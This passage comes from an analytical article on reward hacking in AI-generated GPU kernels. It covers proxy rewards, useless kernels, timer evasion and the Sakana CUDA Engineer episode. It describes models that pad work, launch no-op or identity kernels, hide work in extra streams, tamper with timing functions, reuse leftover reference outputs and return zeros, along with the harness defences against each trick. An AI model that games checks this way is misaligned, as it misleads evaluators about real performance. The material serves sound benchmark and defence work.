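If the small weight replaces the ordinary one, padding raises the reward far more, matching the gain from a 25% cut in run time. If it is a fixed deduction, padding lowers the reward in this example, but more padding on a busier unit would still raise it, since the best-case gain of 0.051 exceeds the 0.03 deduction.

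The judge is another obstacle. It would receive measurements showing that the instruction count had risen by 30% with no change in run time, which a competent judge should recognise as waste. But the measurements would also show that processor utilisation had risen by 18 points, and the designers ask the judge whether the measurements support the purpose of the edit. If that purpose was to keep the processors busier, they do. Without the weight c or examples of the judge's scores on padded kernels, there is no way to estimate how much the judge would lower the reward.

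Even where padding gains points, 0.018 would seldom change the direction of the search. When the system chooses a branch, it adds a bonus to each branch's average reward:

bonus = 1.4 × √(ln(visits to the parent) ÷ visits to this branch)

After five visits to the parent, a branch with one visit gets a bonus of 1.78 and a branch with two visits gets 1.26. The difference of 0.52 is much larger than any plausible gain from padding, so in a six-round search that gain mostly decides between branches visited equally often. The gain matters more at the end, because OptiML returns the KEEP candidate with the highest total reward, which need not be the fastest.

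### What the developers tested

Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy sum can produce "false positives", where the sum improves but the kernel gets slower, and "false negatives", where the kernel gets faster without a clear improvement in the proxies. Both can occur because some counters are only weakly related to run time. For example, a kernel's speed may depend mainly on occupancy, which has no weight in the sum, or an edit may change the instruction mix and move the bottleneck to another unit.

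OptiML also names redundant work as a way to raise utilisation without improving performance. To counter this, it includes timing in the reward and applies a keep filter, and it states that this "prevents most proxy exploitation from being selected as final output". The paper gives no measured rate to support "most". It does not report how many candidates gained points from redundant work, how many of those the filter rejected, or how many became the final kernel.

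OptiML measures how much each component contributes to the search by removing one at a time on five tasks: matrix multiplication, three-dimensional max pooling, multi-head self-attention, ReLU and cross-entropy loss.

| Version of the search | Rounds | Valid kernel at first attempt | Speedup with one attempt | Speedup with ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 6 | 85% | 1.18 | 1.30 |
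| Without proxy reward | 6 | 52% | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Without judge | 6 | 46% | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Without profile-based diagnosis | 6 | 55% | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Full system, smaller budget | 2 | 60% | 1.03 | 1.07 |

The proxies appear to help a good deal, since two rounds of search with them produced a better average result than six rounds without them. A speedup of 0.92 means that the search without proxy reward produced slower kernels than the baseline. For the two tasks where GPT-5.1's own kernel compiled, that kernel was the baseline. For the other three, the baseline was GPT-5.1's kernel after optimisation by OptiML-X, a demanding comparison that helps explain how an optimiser can score below 1.

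Part of the drop from 1.18 to 0.92 may come from a weaker starting kernel. The full system's figures are identical to those the paper reports elsewhere for the complete pipeline, in which OptiML-G writes the starting kernel. The reduced versions may instead have started from other models' kernels. When OptiML-X started from such kernels, its average speedup with one attempt ranged from 1.03 to 1.14. In that case, the proxies would still look useful, since even 1.03 is better than 0.92, but their benefit would be smaller. The table also has no confidence intervals and covers only five tasks.

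Removing the proxy reward cut the share of valid kernels from 85% to 52%, which is also strange. The proxy sum applies only to candidates that have already compiled and passed the tests, so it gives the search no direct information about which edits will fail. It could help indirectly by leading the search to versions that are easier to edit. A difference in the starting kernels would be a simpler explanation.

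The run without diagnosis did nearly as badly as the run without proxy reward. Diagnosis only shows the profiler readings to the model that proposes the edit. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* uses profiler readings only in this way. Its system turns them into written advice for the model, and the reward for a correct kernel is just the logarithm of its speedup.

None of these runs tests the defence against redundant work, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues kept both the time term and the keep filter in all of them. A test would require removing one of the two and counting how many of the resulting kernels had higher utilisation but no better run time. The ablation supports using proxies in a search that has both protections, but it doesn't show how much the protections help.

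### Utilisation figures that do not fit the run times

The published measurements raise a separate problem. Memory utilisation is traffic divided by time and by the card's peak rate. If one kernel moves 10% less data than another on the same card, in half the time, its memory utilisation should be 1.8 times as high.

The ReLU kernels don't follow this rule. GPT-5.1's version took 7.50 and OptiML's took 4.49, while reported memory traffic fell from 263 to 201. Traffic fell by 24% and time by 40%, so the memory must have been busier. Utilisation should have risen from the 41% that the paper reports for the first kernel to about 53%, but the paper reports 32% for the second.

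Other tasks have the same discrepancy. The last column below shows the utilisation OptiML's kernel should have, given the reading for GPT-5.1's kernel and the changes in traffic and run time.

| Task | Run time | Memory traffic | Reported memory utilisation | Expected for OptiML's kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7.50 → 4.49 | 263 → 201 | 41% → 32% | 53% |
| Matrix multiplication | 7.20 → 4.40 | 63 → 70 | 8% → 11% | 15% |
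| Matrix copy | 8.40 → 5.12 | 975 → 793 | 92% → 85% | 123% |

The memory cannot run at 123% of its peak rate, so the copy kernel's run time and profiler readings cannot come from the same stretch of execution. For ReLU, the reported utilisation fell by almost exactly the same proportion as the traffic. This would happen if the interval the profiler measured changed by only about 1% while the timed interval shrank by 40%.

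The absolute numbers support the same conclusion. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report run times in seconds on an A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory. NVIDIA lists the peak memory rate of the NVLink version of that card as 2,039 GB per second. At 92% of that rate, a copy kernel running for 8.40 seconds would move almost 16,000 GB. The traffic column lists 975, without a unit. If the unit is megabytes, the kernel would need only about half a millisecond to move that much at the same rate. Either the times are not in seconds, or they include much more than the profiled kernel.

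One possible explanation is the paper's definition of run time as the average time of either the kernel or the harness, "depending on measurement mode". The harness also allocates memory and prepares the inputs. If the times in the tables include some of that work, an edit could shorten the measured time without making the profiled kernel much faster.

Timing and profiling can also take place under different conditions. OptiML has to do them separately because, as NVIDIA explains, an ordinary timer would include the profiler's overhead. By default, Nsight Compute fixes the processor's clock speed, empties the caches between passes, and runs kernels one after another even if the program would overlap them. A kernel that finds its data in the cache during the timed runs may therefore have to fetch it from main memory during profiling. Such effects could explain part of a mismatch, though a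 fixed clock speed alone would slow both compute-bound kernels and leave the ratio between them much the same.

Another possible explanation is that the percentages are based on active cycles, which exclude the time a unit spends idle. An edit that removes idle time would then shorten the run without raising the reported utilisation. The published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and a reporting error is also possible.

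Whatever the cause, a mismatch between the timed and profiled intervals can distort a reward like OptiML's. Suppose an edit removes a quarter of the traffic of a memory-bound kernel and cuts its run time by a quarter. If the timer and the profiler cover the same interval, memory utilisation stays at, say, 80%, and the reward is 0.10 for time plus 0.11 for reduced traffic. If the profiled interval does not shrink, the reported utilisation drops to 60%, which lowers the total reward from 0.21 to 0.03, even though the kernel is a third faster and moves less data.

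The ReLU kernel would lose points in this way. Its proxy sum, measured against GPT-5.1's version with the memory-bound weights, is 0.08, but it would have been 0.26 with the expected utilisation of 53%. In at least 18 of the 20 tasks, the fastest kernel listed has the lowest memory utilisation, yet the proxy sum for memory-bound kernels gives the most weight to a rise in memory utilisation.

A mismatch would also make padding safer. In the compute-bound example, a 2% slowdown wiped out the gain, partly because a longer run lowers utilisation. If the profiler's interval didn't lengthen with the run, utilisation would stay at 78%, and the padded kernel could run up to 4.5% slower than the baseline before losing its advantage.

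A harness can detect the problem with little extra work, because Nsight Compute reports its own duration for each kernel. Multiplying that duration by the peak memory rate and the reported utilisation should give roughly the reported traffic. Comparing the duration with the timer's result shows whether the two tools measured the same thing. Some difference is normal, since NVIDIA notes that its two profilers report different kernel durations. It recommends fixing the clock speed outside the profiler when comparing them. For programs sensitive to cache state, it suggests rerunning the whole application for each pass, without having the profiler flush the caches.

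## Useless kernels and trivial gains: when the proxy is using custom code

OptiML's proxies are percentages and counts. Several other systems use a much cruder proxy, checking whether the answer contains a newly written kernel. These systems train the language model itself by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward answers more likely. Most write kernels in Triton, a Python-based language that is easier to use than CUDA. Every Triton kernel carries the tag "@triton.jit", so the simplest check is to search the answer for it.

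### Why a new kernel is only a proxy

Developers require custom code because a model could otherwise copy the PyTorch baseline. The copy would give correct output at a speedup of about 1.0, and most reward formulas give points for correctness, so the model could collect those points on every task and never learn to write a kernel.

But a new kernel does not guarantee faster code, which is the goal. AutoTriton, an earlier model, was trained with a reward of zero for any answer without the tag. *DR. KERNEL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on KernelBench's single operations and found that about 10% of its answers still cheated, for example by defining a kernel and never calling it.

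Fast code doesn't always need a new kernel. NVIDIA's cuDNN library contains highly tuned convolutions that are hard to beat. *TritonRL* (Woo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from KernelBook, a training set of Triton code that PyTorch's compiler generated. The code calls an existing library routine for the convolution and uses a Triton kernel only for the small addition that follows. *TritonRL* classes this as invalid Triton code, although it may well be the fastest option. *daVinci-kernel* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects optimisation tips during training and automatically rejects any that suggest falling back on PyTorch or using its compiler. Such rules make sense for teaching a model to write kernels, but a user who only wants speed would not want them.

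### Six ways to include a useless kernel

Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, trained OpenAI's GPT-5 to write Triton kernels for the company Makora. They found six hacks:

| Hack | What the example does | Does a custom kernel run? |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline kernel | Calls PyTorch's own LSTM, a neural-network layer | No |
| Forgotten kernel | Defines a custom kernel and never calls it | No |
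| Ghost optimisation | Puts the custom kernel in a branch that never runs | No |
| Identity kernel | Runs PyTorch's GRU, a similar layer, then copies the result with a custom kernel | Yes |
| No-op kernel | Uses custom kernels to add zeros and multiply by ones | Yes |
| Unused output | Multiplies matrices with a custom kernel, then returns something else | Yes |

The last three examples do redundant work. The identity kernel reads the whole result from memory and writes it back unchanged. The no-op kernel also creates and reads an array of zeros. In the unused-output example, the GPU does a full matrix multiplication and the program discards the answer. This extra work normally makes the program slower than the PyTorch code it contains, so a score based on run time alone would rank it below a plain copy of that code.

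The hacks pay off because the reward also gives points for correctness. A candidate that fails to compile or gives wrong output receives zero. Any other candidate receives:

reward = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x), where x = 1 + speedup − 1.8

The speedup is measured against code from PyTorch's compiler. Suppose a program that only calls PyTorch matches that baseline, and adding an identity kernel, which just copies its input, lowers the speedup to 0.95. If the harness doesn't require a kernel, the reward falls from 0.55 to 0.54. If it gives zero to answers without one, adding the useless copy raises the reward from zero to 0.54.

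Writing a real kernel initially earns less reward than calling PyTorch and copying the result. Before training, GPT-5 produced a correct kernel on 43.7% of first attempts, and its correct kernels averaged 0.73 of the compiler's speed. A correct kernel at that speed earns 0.48, so an honest attempt earns about 0.21 on average. A model that could reliably copy PyTorch's result would earn more than twice as much, until its own kernels improved a great deal.

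Tehrani and colleagues use two defences. The first is a program that starts at the answer's entry point and follows every name it finds. If none leads to a custom kernel, the reward is zero. This catches forgotten kernels and plain calls to PyTorch. It would miss a ghost optimisation, because the kernel's name still appears in the branch that never runs, and it can't catch the three kinds of redundant work, because the kernel does run. The second defence, used for these cases, is GPT-5 as a judge. It checks the code against a list of known hacks and can also flag kinds that are not on the list.

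With these defences in place, training raised the share of correct first attempts to 77.0%. Speed improved much less, from 0.73 to 0.81 times the compiler's. Tehrani and colleagues attribute this partly to a reward that was not strongly tuned for speed, and partly to the trained model solving more of the harder problems.

### Training with and without a hacking check

Liu and colleagues built a harness called KernelGYM and used it to train a family of models called Dr. Kernel. In one of their examples, the task was layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a standard range. The model wrote a Triton kernel but never called it. The code also skipped the real computation whenever PyTorch was in training mode, which is the default, and this inflated the measured speedup.

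KernelGYM therefore records which Triton kernels the GPU launches. It runs each candidate in both training and evaluation modes, and marks it incorrect if it executes no Triton kernel in either. Because the check happens at run time, it also catches ghost optimisations. Identity kernels, no-op kernels and kernels with unused outputs still pass the check, because they launch.

Liu and colleagues tested the check by training Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, with and without it. Both runs started from a version already trained on 8,000 conversations in which GPT-5 wrote and revised kernels. The model then made 16 attempts at each task, with up to three turns per attempt, and saw errors, timings and profiles between turns. Each turn's score was its own reward plus the rewards of later turns, and training compared that score with the average for the other attempts at the same task.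 Earlier methods include the attempt itself in the average, which makes the updates smaller, especially when few attempts are valid.

Liu and colleagues then evaluated both models on KernelBench's short sequences of operations, with the check on. For the model trained without the check, fast_1 (the share of answers that beat PyTorch) stopped improving after about 50 steps. For the model trained with it, fast_1 kept rising and ended higher. The evaluation excluded detected hacks for both models, so the difference suggests that hacking had taken the place of learning as well as inflating the scores.

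The larger, 14-billion-parameter model was trained only with the check. Its hacking rate fell from about 20% to about 3% on the short sequences and was 1.7% on single operations. These rates come from the same kind of check used in training, so they count answers that launch no Triton kernel but not those that launch a useless one.

### Lazy optimisation

With the hacking check in place, fast_1 rose steadily during training, but the share of answers at least 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch levelled off after about 100 steps. AutoTriton had the same weakness. On the short sequences, 30.6% of its answers were faster than PyTorch, but only 9.2% were at least 1.2 times as fast.

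Liu and colleagues call the cause lazy optimisation, where the model writes a real kernel for a trivial part of the job and leaves the rest to PyTorch. In their example, the new kernel performs a simple sum and accounts for 0.014% of the GPU time. If the sum took a similar share of the original program's time, removing it would give a speedup of 1.00014. A speedup of 1.2 requires removing a sixth of the original run time.

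A gain that small is also impossible to measure. Woo and colleagues found that the ratio of two run times typically varied by up to 0.4% in their harness, almost 30 times the size of the gain, so whether such a candidate counts towards fast_1 is close to random.

Liu and colleagues first suspected unstable training. The software that generates answers and the software that updates the model assign slightly different probabilities to the same text, and this mismatch can destabilise learning. Discarding answers with a large mismatch made training smoother but did not raise the ceiling on 1.2-times speedups, so they then changed the reward.

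The original reward was 1 point for a correct answer plus its speedup, capped at 3. The new one adds the share of run time spent in the model's own kernels:

run-time share = time in generated kernels ÷ total GPU time

reward = 1 + speedup + run-time share

An incorrect answer still earns zero. A second change, profiling-based rejection sampling, removes lazy answers from the training data. It keeps each answer with this probability, limited to the range from 0 to 1:

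probability of keeping = (run-time share − 0.3) ÷ 0.1

The filter never keeps answers with a share below 30%, always keeps those above 40%, and has a 50% chance of keeping an answer at 35%. A sharp cut-off at 30% worked less well than this gradual one, but better than no profiling.

The two changes substantially raised the share of 1.2-times speedups. On the short sequences, the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 5.6% before reinforcement learning to 20.0% after it, and the 14-billion-parameter model reached 25.6%. In one successful example, generated kernels took 86.15% of the GPU time. The model left the convolution in PyTorch because it had tried to write its own during training and could not match cuDNN.

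But much of the gain depends on a slow baseline. When Liu and colleagues switched on PyTorch's compiler for the comparison, the larger model's share of 1.2-times speedups fell from 25.6% to 1.9%, and GPT-5's fell from 28.6% to 3.6%. The compiler already combines operations, which is mainly what the models had learned to do.

### Does a slower kernel earn more?

The new term appears to reward slow kernels, because a kernel that takes longer also takes a larger share of the run time. Adding this term to the speedup term protects against that. Liu and colleagues instead argue that the speedup term dominates because the share can never exceed 1, but the speedup is also only about 1 for a program near the baseline's speed.

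Let B be the baseline's run time, G the time in generated kernels and P the time the candidate spends in everything else, mostly PyTorch's kernels. If the timer and the profiler cover the same interval, then:

speedup + run-time share = B ÷ (P + G) + G ÷ (P + G) = (B + G) ÷ (P + G)

When P is smaller than B, this fraction is above 1, and increasing G brings it closer to 1. A slower kernel therefore lowers the reward if the rest of the program stays the same, because the loss in speedup always outweighs the gain in share.

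The protection is weaker when candidates differ in how much of the job they replace. The following cases assume a baseline of 10 ms:

| Candidate | Rest of program | Generated kernels | Total | Speedup | Share | Reward | Kept for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy optimisation | 9.8 ms | 0.1 ms | 9.9 ms | 1.01 | 0.01 | 2.02 | Never |
| Half the work replaced | 4 ms | 4 ms | 8 ms | 1.25 | 0.50 | 2.75 | Always |
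| Same, with a slower kernel | 4 ms | 6 ms | 10 ms | 1.00 | 0.60 | 2.60 | Always |
| Everything replaced, badly | 0 ms | 14 ms | 14 ms | 0.71 | 1.00 | 2.71 | Always |
| Baseline plus a fast copy | 10 ms | 1 ms | 11 ms | 0.91 | 0.09 | 2.00 | Never |
| Baseline plus a slow copy | 10 ms | 8 ms | 18 ms | 0.56 | 0.44 | 2.00 | Always |

Slowing the kernel in the second row from 4 to 6 ms lowers the score by 0.15 points, which matches the algebra. But the program that replaces everything and takes 14 ms scores almost as high as the one that takes 8 ms, and far higher than the lazy one, although it is 40% slower than PyTorch. Scoring programs this way may help training, because a model has to write slow versions of difficult kernels before it can write fast ones, but it would be a poor way to choose which code to use.

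The last two rows are identity kernels, for which P equals B, so the fraction is exactly 1 however long the copy takes. This reward therefore doesn't penalise redundant work, whereas the original reward would have given the slow copy 1.56 and the fast one 1.91. Rejection sampling makes this worse by discarding the fast copy and keeping the slow one. The hacking check doesn't help because the copy does launch.

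Whether training discourages the copy now depends on how its reward compares with those of other attempts at the same task. Once most attempts produce useful kernels, a reward of 2.00 is below average, so training discourages the copy. Early on, when most attempts fail and earn zero, 2.00 is well above average and training encourages it. A judge like Tehrani and colleagues' could prevent this. A rule that gives the share only to candidates that beat the baseline could too, but the model would then get less credit for its early attempts at difficult kernels.

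The cap on speedup creates another exception. Suppose a candidate spends 1 ms in PyTorch and 1 ms in its own kernel, and has a speedup of 5. The speedup counts as 3, so the reward is 4.50. Slowing the kernel to 2 ms leaves the capped speedup at 3 but raises the kernel's share of the runtime from 0.50 to 0.67, so the reward rises to 4.67. Liu and colleagues chose the cap because speedups above 3 are uncommon for current models and often come from timing errors. The problem will matter more as models improve.

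Fu and colleagues use the same reward, and Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *Toward Better HIP Kernel Generation for AMD GPUs* follows Dr. Kernel's reward structure. As a separate safeguard against lazy optimisation, Fu and colleagues' system extracts a tip from an attempt only if the attempt's best speedup exceeds both a fixed minimum and a set multiple of the first turn's speedup. It then reruns the task with the tip to confirm the gain.

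### TritonRL's layered verifiers

Woo and colleagues try to rule out useless kernels before measuring speed. Their first layer checks for the Triton tag. Next, a rule-based program checks whether the code calls its Triton kernels and flags code that relies on PyTorch's ready-made operations. A language model, Qwen3-235B, then judges whether the kernel really does the task. An answer that fails any layer earns nothing for correctness or speed.

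The judge's instructions cover most of the redundant work that the other checks miss. They forbid kernels that copy their input, add zero, multiply by one or omit a necessary step. They also require the kernel to address a known bottleneck, to discourage lazy optimisation. One rejected answer was supposed to perform group normalisation, which rescales groups of values, but its kernel squared every input, discarded the squares and wrote the input back unchanged. Such a copy could pass a numerical test if the inputs already had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, because normalising a large group would hardly change them and KernelBench's comparison allows an error of about 0.01.

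The judge's strictness greatly affects the results. The table shows the percentage of tasks for which a model produced at least one correct answer in ten attempts, first without and then with the checks on what the kernel does.

| Model | Single operations | Short sequences |
|---|---|---|
| AutoTriton | 87 → 57 | 94 → 1 |
| Claude 3.7 | 73 → 63 | 65 → 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 → 69 | 79 → 14 |
| TritonRL, first taught by DeepSeek-R1 | 81 → 78 | 77 → 23 |
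| TritonRL, first taught by GPT-OSS, with varied input sizes | 88 → 88 | 37 → 28 |

Woo and colleagues conclude that, on single operations, AutoTriton relied on shortcuts and their own model learned to write real kernels, and the numbers support this. If the whole task is one matrix multiplication and the answer calls PyTorch to do it, the custom kernel contributes nothing.

The short sequences are harder to interpret. The prompt allows models to replace some operations and "leave others unchanged", but the judge's first rule forbids leaving any core computation to PyTorch. A model can therefore follow the prompt and still be failed for cheating. Dr. Kernel's successful example would also break this rule, because it leaves its convolution in PyTorch. The fall from 94% to 1% probably reflects some real cheating, but part of it comes from this conflict between the prompt and the rule.

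Woo and colleagues also compared the judge's decisions with labels from Claude Opus 4.5 and found false-positive and false-negative rates of 2.0% each. Against human experts, both rates were below 10%, but the experts labelled only 22 kernels. Agreement between two language models suggests that the judge applies its rules consistently, but doesn't show that the rules are right. The list of rules may also need constant additions. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab found that new exploits, often harder to detect, appeared after it patched known ones, and it recommends reading high-scoring kernels by hand.

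### Reward hacking or honest underachievement?

Liu and colleagues treat lazy optimisation as a separate problem from reward hacking. There is a good case for this, because a lazy kernel runs, computes something the task needs and may save a little time. The convolution example also suggests that lack of skill is part of the cause, since the model turned to easier operations after failing at the hard one. Fu and colleagues also count leaving the original code unchanged as lazy optimisation, whereas Liu and colleagues describe copying the baseline as an easy way to collect reward.

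Whether such a small gain counts as hacking depends on the score. If the score is the speedup, a candidate that saves 1% of the run time gets credit for only 1%, so it has underachieved without gaming the score. Fast_1 gives the same candidate as much credit as one that halves the run time. Dr. Kernel's original reward gives it about 2 of 4 possible points, and a copy of the baseline with a useless kernel added would get almost as many. A model that learns to collect those points by replacing one trivial operation in every task is exploiting the score, even if each kernel is real. When the gain is smaller than the timing noise, as with the sum that took 0.014% of the GPU time, the harness cannot distinguish the lazy kernel from a useless one.

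## Measured run time: what it catches and how a timer is fooled

Scoring candidates by measured run time removes the direct reward for busy hardware and for useless kernels. A kernel that copies its input earns nothing unless the program finishes sooner. The case for trusting the timer has four premises:

1. Redundant work either makes a candidate slower, so that it loses points, or takes no extra time and does no harm.
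2. The timer covers all the work that produces the output.
3. The output is correct.
4. The test inputs resemble the inputs the kernel will meet in real use.

If all four hold, a faster candidate is a better one. Most known exploits break one of the last three.

### Redundant work

The padded kernel in the earlier example took 9 ms instead of 8, so its measured speedup was 0.89, whereas a utilisation score would have ranked it above the lean kernel. If the useless reads had taken no extra time, the two kernels would have tied, and which one the search kept would have depended on timing noise.

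A tie in run time is harmless only if run time is all that matters. Extra work uses electricity, and extra data takes up memory that the rest of the program may need. Zhang and colleagues measured peak memory as well as speed and found that 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels used more memory than PyTorch. Such a kernel could run faster than PyTorch and still make a large model run out of memory. Extra work that doesn't slow a kernel running alone may also slow other kernels in a complete program. Designers who care about these effects have to measure them separately.

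### Work the timer misses

A program that launches a kernel continues without waiting for the GPU to finish. KernelBench's original harness therefore placed start and end markers in the main stream, the default queue of GPU work, and measured the time between them. The harness did not time work in any other stream.

*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model by reinforcement learning with speedup as the reward. In the initial implementation, 82 of 250 generated kernels (32.8%) exploited this gap by moving work to extra streams. The measured overall speedup was 18-fold, although the computation was no faster. Instructions in the prompt did not stop the model, so Li and colleagues changed the harness to make the main stream wait for all the others before recording the end marker.

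*SOL-ExecBench* goes further and bans extra streams. This rule is simpler to enforce, but it stops legitimate candidates from running independent kernels at the same time. *CANN Bench* restricts submissions that use extra streams until its software can monitor all streams reliably.

Deferred computation moves the work to after the timed interval. The candidate returns an object that looks like a finished array but holds only the inputs. The calculation runs when the harness compares the output with the reference, so the answer is still correct, but the timer has already stopped. Li and colleagues now check that the output is an ordinary PyTorch array, on the right device and with its own memory, before they accept the time.

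A candidate can use caching to do the work before the timed interval. It stores an answer under the memory address of its input and returns that answer when it receives the same address again. *SOL-ExecBench* prevents this by copying the inputs to a new address, shifted by 256 bytes, for each timed run. A candidate could still recognise inputs by their values, and the benchmark relies on a language model that reads the code to detect this.

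One case in *SOL-ExecBench* could have been an honest mistake. A CUDA graph records a series of kernel launches so that the program can replay them with less overhead. One candidate launched its kernel in a stream that the recording did not cover, so the kernel ran once, during recording, and filled the output with the correct answer. The timed replays then contained no work and took almost no time. Checking the output of a timed run on new inputs would expose this whether or not the model intended it.

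Other candidates tamper with the timer itself. Python lets a program replace most functions while it runs, including those that report the time. *SOL-ExecBench* detects replacements by comparing the memory addresses of the timing functions before and after each run. Some agents embedded compiled machine code in their programs as text, which hides it from anyone reviewing the source. *RealisticTritonBench* avoids many of these problems by timing whole served requests from a separate process, so hidden work either delays the answer or corrupts it.

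Repeating the measurement does not catch any of these tricks. Li and colleagues time each candidate for 30 minutes, running it and the baseline in random order, and discard results that vary too much. If the speedup exceeds 3x or is more than twice the previous best, they repeat the test on a second GPU and require agreement within 10%. These steps reduce noise, but a kernel that runs its work in another stream to escape the timer will look equally fast on every run and on both GPUs.

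The hardware limits described earlier catch some false times. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an H100. The arithmetic takes 0.138 ms at the GPU's peak rate, so any shorter time must be wrong. But if a correctly timed kernel takes 0.5 ms, a candidate with half its work hidden from the timer could be measured at 0.25 ms and pass.

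### Reused memory and the Sakana episode

A candidate can also score well without doing any work if the correct answer is already in memory. This flaw probably caused the best-known failure in the field.

In February 2025 Sakana AI, a Japanese startup, announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which translates PyTorch code into CUDA kernels and then improves them by evolutionary search. As Halfacree (2025) reported in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company claimed that its kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch, and that they ran up to five times as fast as existing CUDA kernels. Gains for complete networks were often smaller, such as a 1.24× speedup for the image model EfficientNetB2.

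Sakana AI had already thrown out some early results because the system had reused answers from an earlier PyTorch run. After the announcement, outside analysts could not verify the published speedups. By 24 February the company had admitted that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The system could also exploit flaws in the benchmark's tasks. The company apologised, strengthened its harness and promised a revised paper.

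The corrected gains were much smaller. Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"* cites a Nikkei Asia report in which Ha gave a preliminary figure of 10% to 100%, or speedups of 1.1 to 2 times. The company's later paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), reports that existing benchmarks have exploitable loopholes and introduces robust-kbench, which has more varied tests.

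Sakana AI's statement did not explain the memory exploit in detail, but *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella et al., 2025) describes a flaw in KernelBench's harness that could explain it. The harness ran the PyTorch reference first and the candidate immediately afterwards. PyTorch reuses memory that a program has released, so when the candidate allocated memory for its output, it could receive the block that still held the reference's answer. A candidate that then wrote only part of its output, or none of it, would pass the comparison, and one that wrote nothing would be faster than any kernel that did the computation.

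Baronio and colleagues fixed this by running the candidate before the reference, so that the reference's answer doesn't exist yet. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* describes a harness that isolates the reference's output from the candidate. Filling the memory with meaningless values first would also work.

A very large speedup is not proof of cheating. Sakana AI claimed a speedup of about 57 times for multiplying a diagonal matrix by another matrix, and Li and colleagues' model legitimately reached 64 times on a KernelBench task of this kind. A diagonal matrix is zero everywhere except along its diagonal, so multiplying by it only rescales each row of the other matrix. But the PyTorch reference code builds the full matrix and multiplies all the zeros.

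### How often each exploit appears

The 589 submissions that *SOL-ExecBench* rejected show which premises the agents broke most often.

| Exploit | Submissions rejected | Share of all submissions | Premise broken | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower precision than required | 259 | 6.4% | Correct output | Stricter error limits |
| Altered timing functions | 134 | 3.3% | Complete timing | Check that the functions are unchanged |
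| Hidden streams | 100 | 2.5% | Complete timing | Ban on extra streams |
| Cached outputs | 67 | 1.6% | Complete timing | New input addresses for each run |

About half of all rejections come from the three exploits in the table that interfere with timing. The rest include code that hid work in background threads and code that stopped calculating after passing its first correctness test.

Hidden streams appeared in 2.5% of these submissions, compared with 32.8% of CUDA-L1's early kernels. Training probably explains much of the difference, because a trick that reinforcement learning rewards on one task can spread to all the model's answers. The *SOL-ExecBench* agents also worked under a stricter harness, so they had less reason to repeat a trick that failed.

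### Is lower precision cheating?

The largest group of rejected candidates in the table, which is also the most debatable, did the calculation at lower precision and converted the answer back to 32 bits. About a third of the benchmark's tasks mainly use 32-bit numbers. Using 16 bits instead halves the data to move and lets the GPU use faster arithmetic units, but each number holds fewer digits.

If a task specifies 32-bit arithmetic, a 16-bit kernel solves an easier task. The user may need the extra digits, and the converted output doesn't show that they are missing. But many neural networks tolerate lower precision, and engineers often choose it deliberately. *SOL-ExecBench* allows it for some tasks if the input and output formats match and the errors stay within tight limits.

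Whether it counts as cheating therefore depends on what the task allows, and on whether the baseline is allowed to do the same. TF32, the faster mode mentioned earlier, has the same range as 32-bit numbers but keeps fewer digits, and can make large matrix multiplications up to eight times as fast. A candidate that uses TF32 may be a good program, but if the baseline doesn't use it too, the speedup is little evidence of the quality of the candidate's kernels.

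Error limits are an imperfect way to enforce a rule about precision, because rounding makes the results of even kernels that follow the rule differ slightly from PyTorch's. Zhang and colleagues estimate that such errors can reach about 0.0006 and therefore allow a difference of 0.001. When they tightened the limit to 0.0001, the share of single operations that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99% to 83%, while its average speedup rose from 0.90 to 1.25. The average rose without any kernel becoming faster, because the strict limit removed tasks with long sums, on which the model's kernels were mostly slow.

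A clearer rule would state the permitted precision in advance and give the baseline the same setting. The harness also has to protect that setting. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* reports candidates that changed PyTorch's precision for the whole process, which can also change the baseline's speed. The paper's harness restores the required precision before timing the baseline.

### A faster baseline and hidden tests

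Zhang and colleagues applied both remedies in KernelBench-Verified. They switched on TF32 for the PyTorch baseline and required each kernel to pass on four versions of the inputs: the originals and copies multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1.

On the short sequences of operations, the faster baseline alone cut GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests then lowered it to 0.85. On single operations, the hidden tests alone cut it from 1.37 to 1.17, and the faster baseline then lowered it to 0.90. Many single operations involve no matrix multiplication, so TF32 does not speed them up, but they are simple enough to allow shortcuts.

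Across the seven models, the hidden tests rejected at least one previously accepted kernel on 35 of the 250 tasks. The test that flipped the signs of the inputs caught the most. The ReLU kernel described earlier, which returned its input unchanged, failed that test. It would have passed tests that varied only the input's shape, because it also contained a real ReLU kernel for inputs of any other shape.

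Baronio and colleagues saw reward hacking most often in small models that could not solve the tasks, and they explain that a hack was likely the only way for those models to get any reward. That does not fully explain this case, because GPT-5.5 wrote and included a correct ReLU kernel but still took the shortcut.

Some of the rejected kernels contained ordinary bugs. One calculated the variance of a group of numbers by subtracting two large, nearly equal quantities, which loses precision. Its error was below 0.0001 on the original inputs but reached 0.236 when the numbers were three times as large.

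Zhang and colleagues also removed three faulty tasks whose correct output is always zero. GPT-5.5's code for these tasks exploited this by returning zeros, for speedups of 71x, 34x and 235x. The output was correct for every possible input, so no correctness test could have rejected the code.

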